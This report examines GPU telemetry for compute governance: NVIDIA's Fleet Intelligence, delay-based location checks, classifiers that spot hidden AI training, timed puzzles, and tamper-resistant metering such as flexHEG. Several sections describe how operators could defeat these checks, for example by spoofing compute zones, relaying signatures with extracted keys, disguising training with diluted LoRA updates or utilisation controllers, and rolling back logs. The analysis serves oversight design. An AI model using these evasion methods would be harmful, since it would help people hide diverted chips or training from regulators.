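NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for keeping GPUs running. At the time, it called the tool "an opt-in, customer-installed service" and denied that its GPUs contained hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. NVIDIA made the tool generally available on 11 May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN (NVIDIA, 2026). It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

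The agent is open source and read-only. NVIDIA uses "read-only" to mean that the agent does not change the server's configuration. It collects only data about the machine, and customers can confirm this by reading the source code or saving a sample of the output. These features help an operator who worries about what NVIDIA can see, but they don't help NVIDIA detect an operator who falsifies the readings. The published code makes it easier to build an altered agent, and NVIDIA's documentation does not describe a check that would reject one.

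The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation only works on the newer two:

| Generation | Telemetry | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | Unclear | No |
| Hopper | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, outside confidential mode |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes, outside confidential mode |

The first row is unclear because the agent's installation check accepts Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs, but the list of supported GPUs published with the agent's code omits them (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* is the source for the limit to machines outside confidential mode.

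An H100 can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use them, perhaps because Hopper's attestation was built for confidential mode. So even an H100's identity reaches NVIDIA as ordinary data from the driver. An administrator could replace one GPU's serial number with another's, and no signature check would detect the substitution.

In November 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that computing companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and it was unclear whether existing partners had to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarises the report.

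On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. NVIDIA describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls. It says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

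The announcement left much of the enforcement unspecified. TecnoAndroid (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave neither a timetable nor a method for verifying location, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* found no procedures or penalties for companies that fail to comply. International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a regional base in Malaysia, would adopt the tool if doing so helped customers get approval for GPUs, sales executive Richard Rudometkin told Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

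When the service was still optional, Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that option for the companies it covers, but it doesn't make the telemetry harder to falsify, because the agent still runs on a server that the provider administers.

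Unsigned readings are good enough for a company that monitors its own GPUs to find failing parts. An auditor can't rely on them alone, because a company that wants to hide a diverted shipment has a reason to falsify them.

### What the hardware signs

Press accounts give different impressions of what the chip attests to. Before the release, TRT World reported that the new software relied on the GPU's confidential-computing functions and let operators measure computing performance, which could suggest that the chip signs its performance data. TecnoAndroid describes the cryptographic check more narrowly, as confirming that the components are authentic and their configuration is intact.

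NVIDIA's technical documentation supports the narrower description. The confusion probably comes from the word "measurements". NVIDIA writes in its launch post that the agent obtains measurements from the GPU and that these are digitally signed. But in attestation, a measurement is usually a hash of firmware or a record of a setting, not a reading of power or utilisation.

NVIDIA's verification service compares the signed measurements with reference values that NVIDIA produces when it builds the VBIOS. This works for firmware because every genuine copy has the same hash, but it could not work for power readings, because NVIDIA cannot know at build time how much power a particular GPU should draw at 2 p.m. on a particular day.

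The agent also handles telemetry and attestation separately. It exports telemetry every minute and runs attestation every 24 hours by default, and an administrator can turn off either one without the other. Hopper GPUs send telemetry without attestation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows the integrity check on a machine's "Status" tab and the power and utilisation graphs on another tab.

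Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware signs evidence of its identity and configuration but not its usage readings, so a green integrity check beside a usage graph does not authenticate the graph. Signed usage counters remain a proposal.

### How network delay can limit a chip's location

Identity alone is not enough to catch smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Dummy server shells allegedly stood in for the real machines, which went abroad after inspections. Requiring a daily signed report would expose a shell, which has no GPU to sign it, but the real server could keep sending valid reports from China.

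Fleet Intelligence, as documented, offers little protection against an operator who lies about where his machines are. It groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre, a state or a country, but the operator chooses the zone. He could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called "Singapore". The server's IP address is not reliable evidence of its location either.

Before the release, an NVIDIA official described a method that is harder to fool. According to TRT World, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers. The user guide does not describe such a test, and NVIDIA has not publicly explained how the location checks it announced in November will work. It is therefore unclear whether Fleet Intelligence uses network delay today.

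The method depends on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If NVIDIA's server sends a message and receives the reply after T milliseconds, the message had at most T/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so

distance ≤ 200 × T/2 kilometres

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the responder within 1,000 kilometres of the verifier. The true distance is usually much smaller, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. A delay measurement can only place a GPU somewhere within a circle, often a large one, although Jacobs wrote that Fleet Intelligence can "pinpoint" each GPU. Signals travel faster through air than through glass, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier who thought the operator might have a chain of radio towers would use 1,500 kilometres instead.

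An operator can make a GPU look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the signal needs a minimum time to travel. Suppose NVIDIA has a server in Singapore, and a company claims that its GPU is across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A reply within 2 milliseconds would put the responder within 200 kilometres. If the GPU is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds.

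A slow reply proves very little about a GPU's location. A GPU in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to answer over a congested network, and that delay is consistent with any location within 3,000 kilometres, including Shenzhen. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to rule out the more distant places. If every reply is slow, the verifier needs other evidence.

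The test also needs servers in the right places. Hanoi is about 860 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a reply that reaches a server in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds could come from either city. To rule out Shenzhen, the reply would have to arrive in less than about 8.6 milliseconds.

The chip's own processing time makes the circle larger. If the chip must sign its reply, and the signature takes at least p milliseconds, the limit becomes

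distance ≤ 200 × (T − p)/2 kilometres

If a chip takes between 80 and 100 milliseconds to sign, the verifier can safely subtract only 80 milliseconds from the response time, because the reply may have been a fast one. A reply that arrives after 100 milliseconds then shows only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometres, even if it is in the next room. The estimate is useful only if the chip signs quickly or takes almost exactly the same time each time.

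### When something else answers for the chip

Delay shows how far away the responder is, but the responder might not be the GPU. An operator with a GPU in Shenzhen could put a cheap computer in Johor to answer for the GPU. If NVIDIA timed an ordinary network message and requested the signed report separately, the computer in Johor could answer the message at once and forward the report request to Shenzhen, and both checks would pass.

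The verifier can prevent this by timing the signed reply itself. It sends a new random number from Singapore, and the GPU has to sign it within the time limit. The cheap computer cannot produce the signature, and forwarding the number to Shenzhen and back would take at least 26 milliseconds.

This defence fails if the operator extracts the GPU's private key and copies it to the computer in Johor. That computer can then sign the random number and reply within 2 milliseconds, while the GPU trains a model in Shenzhen. The valid signature and short delay show only that a copy of the key is within 200 kilometres of Singapore.

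Under Fleet Intelligence, a distance check would be easier to defeat on Hopper chips, because their operators would not have to extract anything. Without a signed report to time, NVIDIA could measure only the distance to whichever computer was using the agent's login token, which an administrator can copy in seconds.

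## What can usage measurements reveal about a workload?

Even accurate readings from a data centre's GPUs measure only physical effects, such as power draw and memory use, and don't include the AI model or its data. In tests on up to eight GPUs, these effects were usually enough to distinguish training from running a finished model, even when researchers disguised the training. They are much weaker evidence of which model someone trained.

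### Why training looks different

Running a finished model, or inference, takes a forward pass, in which data goes through the network and an answer comes out. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each of the model's weights, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, and its power draw dips.

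Training repeats these steps in a regular cycle. A study quoted in *training vs inference*, a web page of technical notes, found that power draw could change by up to 37.5 per cent of provisioned capacity within two seconds during training, compared with at most 9 per cent during inference.

In early work on recognising GPU jobs from telemetry, no one tried to disguise the jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered researchers 3,430 labelled jobs, with 60-second samples of seven GPU readings. The dataset is now mainly of historical interest because, according to *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025), it comes from 2021 and V100 GPUs and contains far more image-processing networks than language models.

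### Tests with disguised training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard GPU readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their 1,404 runs covered nine models of NVIDIA GPU and included AI training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They used the data to build a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was 98.2 per cent accurate at detecting whether a GPU was running AI training.

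The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work, but it could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a company's 10,000 GPUs were training, one check would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 303 of the others, so about three in four alarms would be false. Repeating the check would help if the errors were random, but a non-training job that resembles training might trigger an alarm every time.

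Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise workloads and retraining the classifier to detect them. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Some worked very well against a classifier trained only on undisguised jobs, and one, which used a feedback controller to keep adjusting the GPU's utilisation, evaded it every time.

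To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, it was trained on all but one family of them and tested on the one left out. It detected 95.2 per cent of the disguised AI training on average, or 92.2 per cent including attacks by someone who knew how the classifier worked. One such attack exploited the classifier's five-second windows by running four seconds of AI training across the boundary between two windows, so that it filled only two seconds of each and both looked mostly like other work.

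The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who knew the classifier reduced detection to 42.6 per cent by hiding short LoRA updates among long stretches of inference.

Training across several GPUs was harder to hide because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of this training under every disguise tested. But Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight GPUs at once, and they did not write custom low-level GPU programs, which a well-funded developer might do.

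Some disguises are also visible in power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer with a power meter at the wall, several kept the CPU so busy that components other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only an external measurement. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before.

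Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. Even without examples of the tested disguise in its training data, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised training in three cases and between 48 and 88 per cent in the fourth, diluted LoRA. Adding a rule to detect the brief power dip of an optimiser update raised the diluted LoRA figure to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule after studying this disguise. An operator who knew about the rule could try to hide the dip.

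| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The GPU's own counters | A probe on the power cables |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, inference or non-AI) |
| Detection of the hardest unseen disguise | 42.6% | 48–88%, before the added rule |

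The percentages are not directly comparable because the workloads and disguises differed. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings also covered only prompt processing. A working chatbot server spends much of its time generating answers, which uses less power for longer, so its false-alarm rate could be different.

### Estimating the amount of computation

A regulator may also want to know how much computation a company has used, since some rules apply only above a threshold. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An estimate from hardware is

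total FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. In one of the guidelines' examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 1 billion parameters (another word for weights) takes 370,000 hours on H100s and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That could mean 1,000 chips running for 370 hours, or 1.33 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the example implies a utilisation of 49 per cent:

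1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.49 × 1.33 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.5 × 10²³

A relative error in utilisation produces the same relative error in the total. If the regulator believed that utilisation was 59 per cent, it would calculate a total of 7.8 × 10²³, which is 20 per cent too high. The GPU's basic utilisation figure could cause a larger error, since it can read 100 per cent while much of the chip is idle. Using that reading in this example would give about twice the true total.

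The peak rate can be wrong too. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the rate, so a regulator who assumed 16-bit arithmetic when the company used 8-bit would use half the correct peak.

Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared this method with hardware-based estimates in 23 cases. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study treats this difference as tolerable because legal thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, although it could matter for a company just below a threshold.

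The same formula shows why a total does not identify a model. A total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP could train a model with 10 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion. A larger total does not imply a larger model either. Another of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained with only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than an eighth of the total for the 1-billion-parameter model.

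A total for a whole data centre also includes inference and abandoned experiments. The Joint Research Centre study recommends excluding abandoned experiments from a model's total, but hardware counters do not record which experiments a company later abandoned.

A classifier could separate inference from other work, but some inference is part of training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP choosing each move in its practice games and only about 10¹¹ FLOP learning from it. The study counts both as training, so a classifier that looked for backward passes and updates might miss over 99 per cent of that training computation. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate many answers between updates. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their training runs.

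### Inferring use from timed puzzles

All these estimates need trustworthy readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what a verifier could learn without trusting either the host computer or the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is secretly running an AI model, the puzzle competes with the model for circuits or memory, so the answer should arrive late.

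They tested four kinds of puzzle, which put pressure on different parts of the chip.

To solve a hash puzzle, a GPU must find an input whose hash falls below a target value. It can only do this by guessing, while the verifier can check the answer with one hash. Each guess also uses a lot of memory, which makes it harder to hand the work to a CPU or a specialised hashing chip. Solving times vary widely because each guess succeeds or fails by chance. If the average is two seconds, an honest GPU will take more than four seconds about 14 per cent of the time, so the verifier needs at least 20 or so answers before drawing a conclusion.

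A verifiable delay function is a calculation that the GPU must do one step at a time. The GPU repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, starting with 3 and dividing by 55 gives 9, then 26, then 16. In the experiments, the GPU ran many separate chains of about a million squarings each. More processors can run more chains but cannot finish one chain sooner. The timing is much more regular than for hash puzzles, so the verifier needs fewer samples.

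A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The GPU multiplies two large grids of random numbers, A and B, to get a third, C, and repeats this with new grids until a hash that includes C falls below a target. The verifier does not need to redo the multiplication. It picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks that

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far less work, and a wrong C passes each check at most half the time. After five checks with different lists, the chance of accepting a wrong C is at most 1 in 32.

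A memory-residency test checks whether certain data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier fills a large part of that memory with random data, then requests hashes that depend on the data at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection.

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash puzzles and delay functions on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU, and the other two tests on an H100. Running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test with 60 gigabytes of random data gave the clearest result, with answers taking over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to fit alongside the random data and pushed some of it out.

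In ten-minute trials, the three computing puzzles used extra power and memory, and the language models ran noticeably slower when the hash puzzles or delay functions ran continuously. The memory test had little effect on power or speed because it ran only occasionally, but on an 80-gigabyte H100 it would leave the customer only 20 gigabytes of memory. It would suit a GPU that is supposed to be idle better than one doing permitted work.

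A late answer to a puzzle may mean that something else is using the GPU, but it doesn't show whether that work is training or inference. The operator could also have another GPU of the same model answer the puzzles. Monfared and colleagues accept this because their method tries to identify the type of GPU, not the individual chip. A regulator could challenge all of a company's declared GPUs at once, but an undeclared GPU could still help answer. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not proofs, and they have not set thresholds for suspicious delays or measured how often the method would be wrong.

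### What detailed measurements disclose

Measurements that help a regulator recognise a workload can also expose the secrets of a company or its customers. Rahman and Tajdari cite research by Maia and colleagues, who inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered models' weights through physical measurements, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each token.

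Processor counters can reveal private information too. *TranScope* (2026) used CPU counters to distinguish a model's training data from other data. For one image model, the average readings for the two groups differed by 2.52 standard deviations, a very large gap. If a hospital had trained a model on its patients' scans, someone with such readings might be able to tell whether a particular person had been a patient there.

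*Shape and Substance* (2026) describes an attack on models that process images on a user's own computer. An image's shape determines how many tiles these models divide it into, so the amount of work gives a clue about the image. The attacker needs only an ordinary program on the same machine, because Linux often lets such programs read usage counters.

Intel and AMD have handled this risk differently. *TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, reports that Intel restricts access to the counters of confidential virtual machines, which makes it harder for a cloud company to detect abnormal behaviour. AMD lets the host read these counters, which can leak the tenant's information. *TEEcorrelate* proposes weakening the correlation between the real values and those the host sees.

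A regulator can reduce the risk by collecting less detail:

| Measurement | What a regulator could learn | What it might disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly total of operations | Whether a company had done enough computation to exceed a threshold | The scale of its work |
| GPU readings once a second | Whether a GPU was probably training | When the company trains models and when its customers are active |
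| Detailed performance counters | What kind of inference a GPU was running | Details of the model and possibly its data |
| Millions of power readings a second | Whether a GPU was probably training, from a five-second recording | Possibly the model's design |

Collecting detailed counters can also slow a workload. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 24 counters to identify types of inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but this added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. A one-minute job would therefore take between 13 and 54 minutes.

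Combining many users' readings is another way to protect privacy. *Penrose* (2025) proposes encrypting GPU measurements and adding them together, so that chip designers see how heavily people use each part of the hardware but not any individual's readings. The totals suit product research, but a regulator could not use them to find one hidden training run among thousands of ordinary jobs.

A regulator could run a classifier inside a trusted execution environment and receive only its output. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers such environments promising for monitoring but questions whether their security assumptions are acceptable. The regulator could also sample less often. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. They did not test how much less the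 slower recordings reveal about the model.

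## How could a root of trust make telemetry resistant to tampering?

Operators can falsify a GPU's telemetry because their own software carries the readings out of the chip. To prevent this, the chip could count its own work and sign the totals before that software receives them. NVIDIA's GPUs already have some of the necessary parts, including a protected signing key.

### What trusted telemetry needs

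Suppose the data-centre owner who told a regulator that he only runs finished models is secretly training a new one on his H100s. The regulator wants a signed record of each chip's activity every minute.

Trusted telemetry needs counters that the host cannot write to. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power use, but NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging. Monfared and colleagues warn that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them. The chip could have a second set of counters that only a security processor can reset, so engineers could still reset the ordinary ones while tuning their programs.

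Firmware has to read the counters and write the record, so the owner might try to load firmware that halves every total. Secure boot would reject that firmware, but the owner could still install a genuine older release that does no metering. The chip's attestation report must cover the metering code so that the regulator can insist on an approved version. The code also has to run inside the GPU, because NVIDIA's attestation does not cover the driver.

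The chip's owner could ignore its records and write false ones instead. Signing the records with a key that stays inside the chip prevents this, provided the chip signs only totals that its own metering code produced.

Someone hiding a training run might delete the records from those hours. Each record can include a hash of the previous one, so that deleting or altering a record breaks the chain and exposes the tampering.

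Chaining the log's records does not stop someone from restoring an earlier copy. They could save the log on Monday, train a model until Friday and then restore Monday's copy. The chip would continue from Monday's last record, and the new chain would be valid. The chip therefore needs to number the records with a counter that can only increase, even if the power fails. If Monday's log ended at record 4,000 and the counter had reached 9,760 by Friday, the mismatch would reveal that four days of records were missing.

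A small amount of protected memory that keeps its contents without power is a better place for this counter than fuses. A chip that burned a fuse every minute would use 525,600 a year. It could instead burn one at each restart and count the minutes in ordinary memory, but then nobody could tell how many minutes were missing just before a restart.

The chain shows the order of the records but not their dates. If a ban on training began on 1 March, the owner could train in March with the chip's clock set to February. The regulator can narrow down the dates by sending the chip a random number, which the chip adds to the log. Any record that follows the number must have been made after the regulator sent it and before the regulator received the record. A chip with no network connection needs its own protected clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,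 2025) includes accurate timekeeping among its requirements.

Finally, the owner can stop telemetry by unplugging the network cable. Cryptography cannot prevent this, so the regulator has to expect a record from every registered chip and investigate if one doesn't arrive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal for this purpose.

Most missed reports will have innocent causes. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. The regulator can distinguish many network faults from evasion by requiring the chip to store its records and send them later. If the chip cannot work without recording, a gap in the stored log means the chip was off.

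| Requirement | Do NVIDIA's current GPUs have it? |
|---|---|
| Counters the host cannot write | No |
| Attestation of the metering code | Partly: attestation covers firmware, but NVIDIA has no firmware that signs usage records |
| A signing key the host cannot use | Yes, but it signs only attestation reports |
| A hash-linked usage log | No |
| A sequence number that survives a power cut | NVIDIA's attestation claims do not include one |
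| Trusted time | Partly: a verifier's random number can date an attestation report, but not usage readings |
| A response to missing reports | This depends on the verifier, not the chip |

### A worked record

A record for one H100 might look like this:

| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A serial number | 8 |
| Interval | 60 seconds from 14:00 on 1 March | 8 |
| Arithmetic operations | 2.94 × 10¹⁶ | 8 |
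| Memory traffic | 110 terabytes | 8 |
| NVLink traffic | 12 terabytes | 8 |
| Energy | 39,000 joules | 8 |
| Sequence number | 4,812 | 8 |
| Previous hash | SHA-384 hash of record 4,811 | 48 |
| Signature | 384-bit elliptic-curve signature | 96 |
| Total | | 200 |

The energy figure corresponds to an average of 650 watts. The chip could estimate the number of operations from its clock speed and the share of time its tensor cores are active, which *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines into a measure of utilisation. If the tensor cores are active 56 per cent of the time and the clock runs at 87.5 per cent of its maximum, the chip is working at about 49 per cent of its peak rate. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that gives 2.94 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute.

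The firmware also needs the number format, because the peak rate depends on it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* gets its readings through DCGM, which runs on the operator's server. In a trusted design, the security processor would have to collect them directly.

If the owner changes the number of operations to 10¹⁵, the signature is no longer valid. If he deletes record 4,812, the sequence jumps from 4,811 to 4,813, and record 4,813 contains the hash of a record he cannot produce. He could still withhold the most recent records, because no later record refers to them. The regulator therefore also has to know how many records to expect.

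For 100,000 chips reporting once a minute, the daily volume is

100,000 × 1,440 × 200 bytes = 28.8 gigabytes

This averages about 2.7 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection could handle. Each chip produces 288 kilobytes a day, so 90 days of its records would take up only 26 megabytes.

Signatures that can withstand a quantum computer are much larger. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant methods for certificates and updates. The strongest version of ML-DSA, the method Caliptra supports, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes. Using it increases each record to 4,731 bytes and the daily volume to 681 gigabytes, almost 24 times as much.

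Because the hash chain links the records, the chip can sign only the last one of each hour and still protect the 59 before it. This reduces the daily volume to about 26 gigabytes, slightly less than with an ordinary signature every minute. However, the regulator has to wait up to an hour to confirm a record, and a power cut can leave the latest records unsigned.

### Where to put the meter

The quickest option is new firmware for processors already on the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this promising because these processors can read the chip's internal state and attackers would find it hard to alter signals inside the chip. An update could also reach GPUs that customers already own. But only NVIDIA can sign such an update for its GPUs, and outside auditors would struggle to check how the firmware behaves on a closed chip.

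New firmware might be able to block the host's access to the counters, since confidential mode already restricts most of the chip's control registers. Firmware could not add missing hardware, such as protected memory for the sequence number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards adapting the existing counters as the cheapest approach and the weakest against a determined adversary, and recommends it for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

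Another option is to add an open security block, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, to future accelerators. The block would have its own protected keys, and every chip made from that design would contain it. Auditors could read the block's design, but the accelerator's designer would still have to connect it to trustworthy counters. Otherwise the meter would have the same weakness as Caliptra's passive mode and protect values that were already wrong.

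The meter could also be a separate processor through which the accelerator's data must pass. It would not have to rely on the accelerator's own reports of its traffic, and another company could make it. Handling the data fast enough would be difficult. Petrie and Aarne give rates for an H100 of about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. A processor farther from the chip has less data to handle but can monitor less of the chip's work.

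| | New firmware | Added block | Separate processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it work with existing accelerators? | Yes, if the vendor signs an update | No | Possibly |
| Where do the counts come from? | Existing counters | Counters that the designer connects to the block | Passing data, with counters or power readings from the accelerator |
| Can outsiders audit it? | With difficulty | The block, but perhaps not the rest of the chip | Yes, if its design is open |
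| Main weakness | Depends on hardware built for other purposes | Takes years to reach most data centres | An attacker may try to bypass it |

A temporary alternative is to keep the log in software on the CPU. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on this. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine first loads. They also sign a session key, which signs any code or data loaded later. The resulting log can show how someone trained a particular model, but the owner can avoid logging by training another model with different software.

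### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal for a separate processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator sealed in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how people use the accelerator. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, including the one that signs its reports. It can also permanently disable the accelerator.

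The guarantee processor would check claims locally and release only the result. For example, a company could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. Petrie and colleagues want the processor to be open source so that rival countries can inspect it.

For robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favour a version in which data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through an "interlock". The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. The guarantee processor can then identify which chips are working together, which an individual chip's usage counters do not show.

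Signed totals from individual chips don't show whether the chips worked on the same model. An owner could report truthfully that his chips performed 10²⁶ operations, but falsely claim that they were for several unrelated models. To help with this, Petrie and Aarne propose attaching a list of operation counts to all data that moves between accelerators. Each interlock keeps the highest count it has received for each chip that contributed to its own data.

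A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. B reports 3,000, A adds its own 2,000 again, and the total becomes 5,000. A list with a separate entry for each chip would give the correct total of 3,000, and would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

The owner might also train part of the model elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as ordinary training data. The interlock could record a hash of any outside data so an auditor could later check where it came from. Another defence is to delay outside data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ operations in successive runs would take at least 30 months.

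Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can count arithmetic operations indirectly, using the accelerator's counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use. To check this information, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations. They suggest making this processor as powerful as one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main processing units. If it rechecked one operation in 192 and the owner lied about 1,000 operations, it would have about a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. This assumes that the owner cannot predict which operations it will check.

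The most ambitious version would log every operation and data movement, allowing much more detailed checks than usage totals do. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of records a second, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. This is 3,000 times the volume of the 200-byte per-minute records, so the devices would have to analyse most of it locally.

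### Adding an interlock to existing machines

Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface card the best component for outsiders to modify. It already sits between the accelerators and the wider data-centre network, and companies can replace it, as Amazon has done with its own cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks. Some existing cards can also run programs and encrypt data at up to 800 gigabits a second.

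The card would miss some traffic, because GPUs in the same server or NVL72 rack communicate over NVLink and their data does not have to pass through the card. The card could instead read the GPU's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify what it reads. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading that memory directly.

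Replacing the server's management controller would be easier because the accelerators depend on it less. The controller already receives power readings, but it is not on the main data path, so an owner could falsify its inputs more easily.

### Cost, time and readiness

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, processor, logging and automated checks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding final integration. These figures come from the device's proposers and don't include installing it in data centres.

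Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if the device fits easily into existing machines. Their estimates imply that building it into accelerators would take longer, 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to replace the old one in frontier AI development. The second range comes from research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, on how quickly NVIDIA's installed chips turn over.

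*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate for on-chip mechanisms of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. It rates 20 mechanisms by readiness:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Coarse power monitoring | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
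| Remote attestation that can resist a state | Requires research and development |
| On-chip metering | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG reports | Requires research and development |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties' keys | Speculative |

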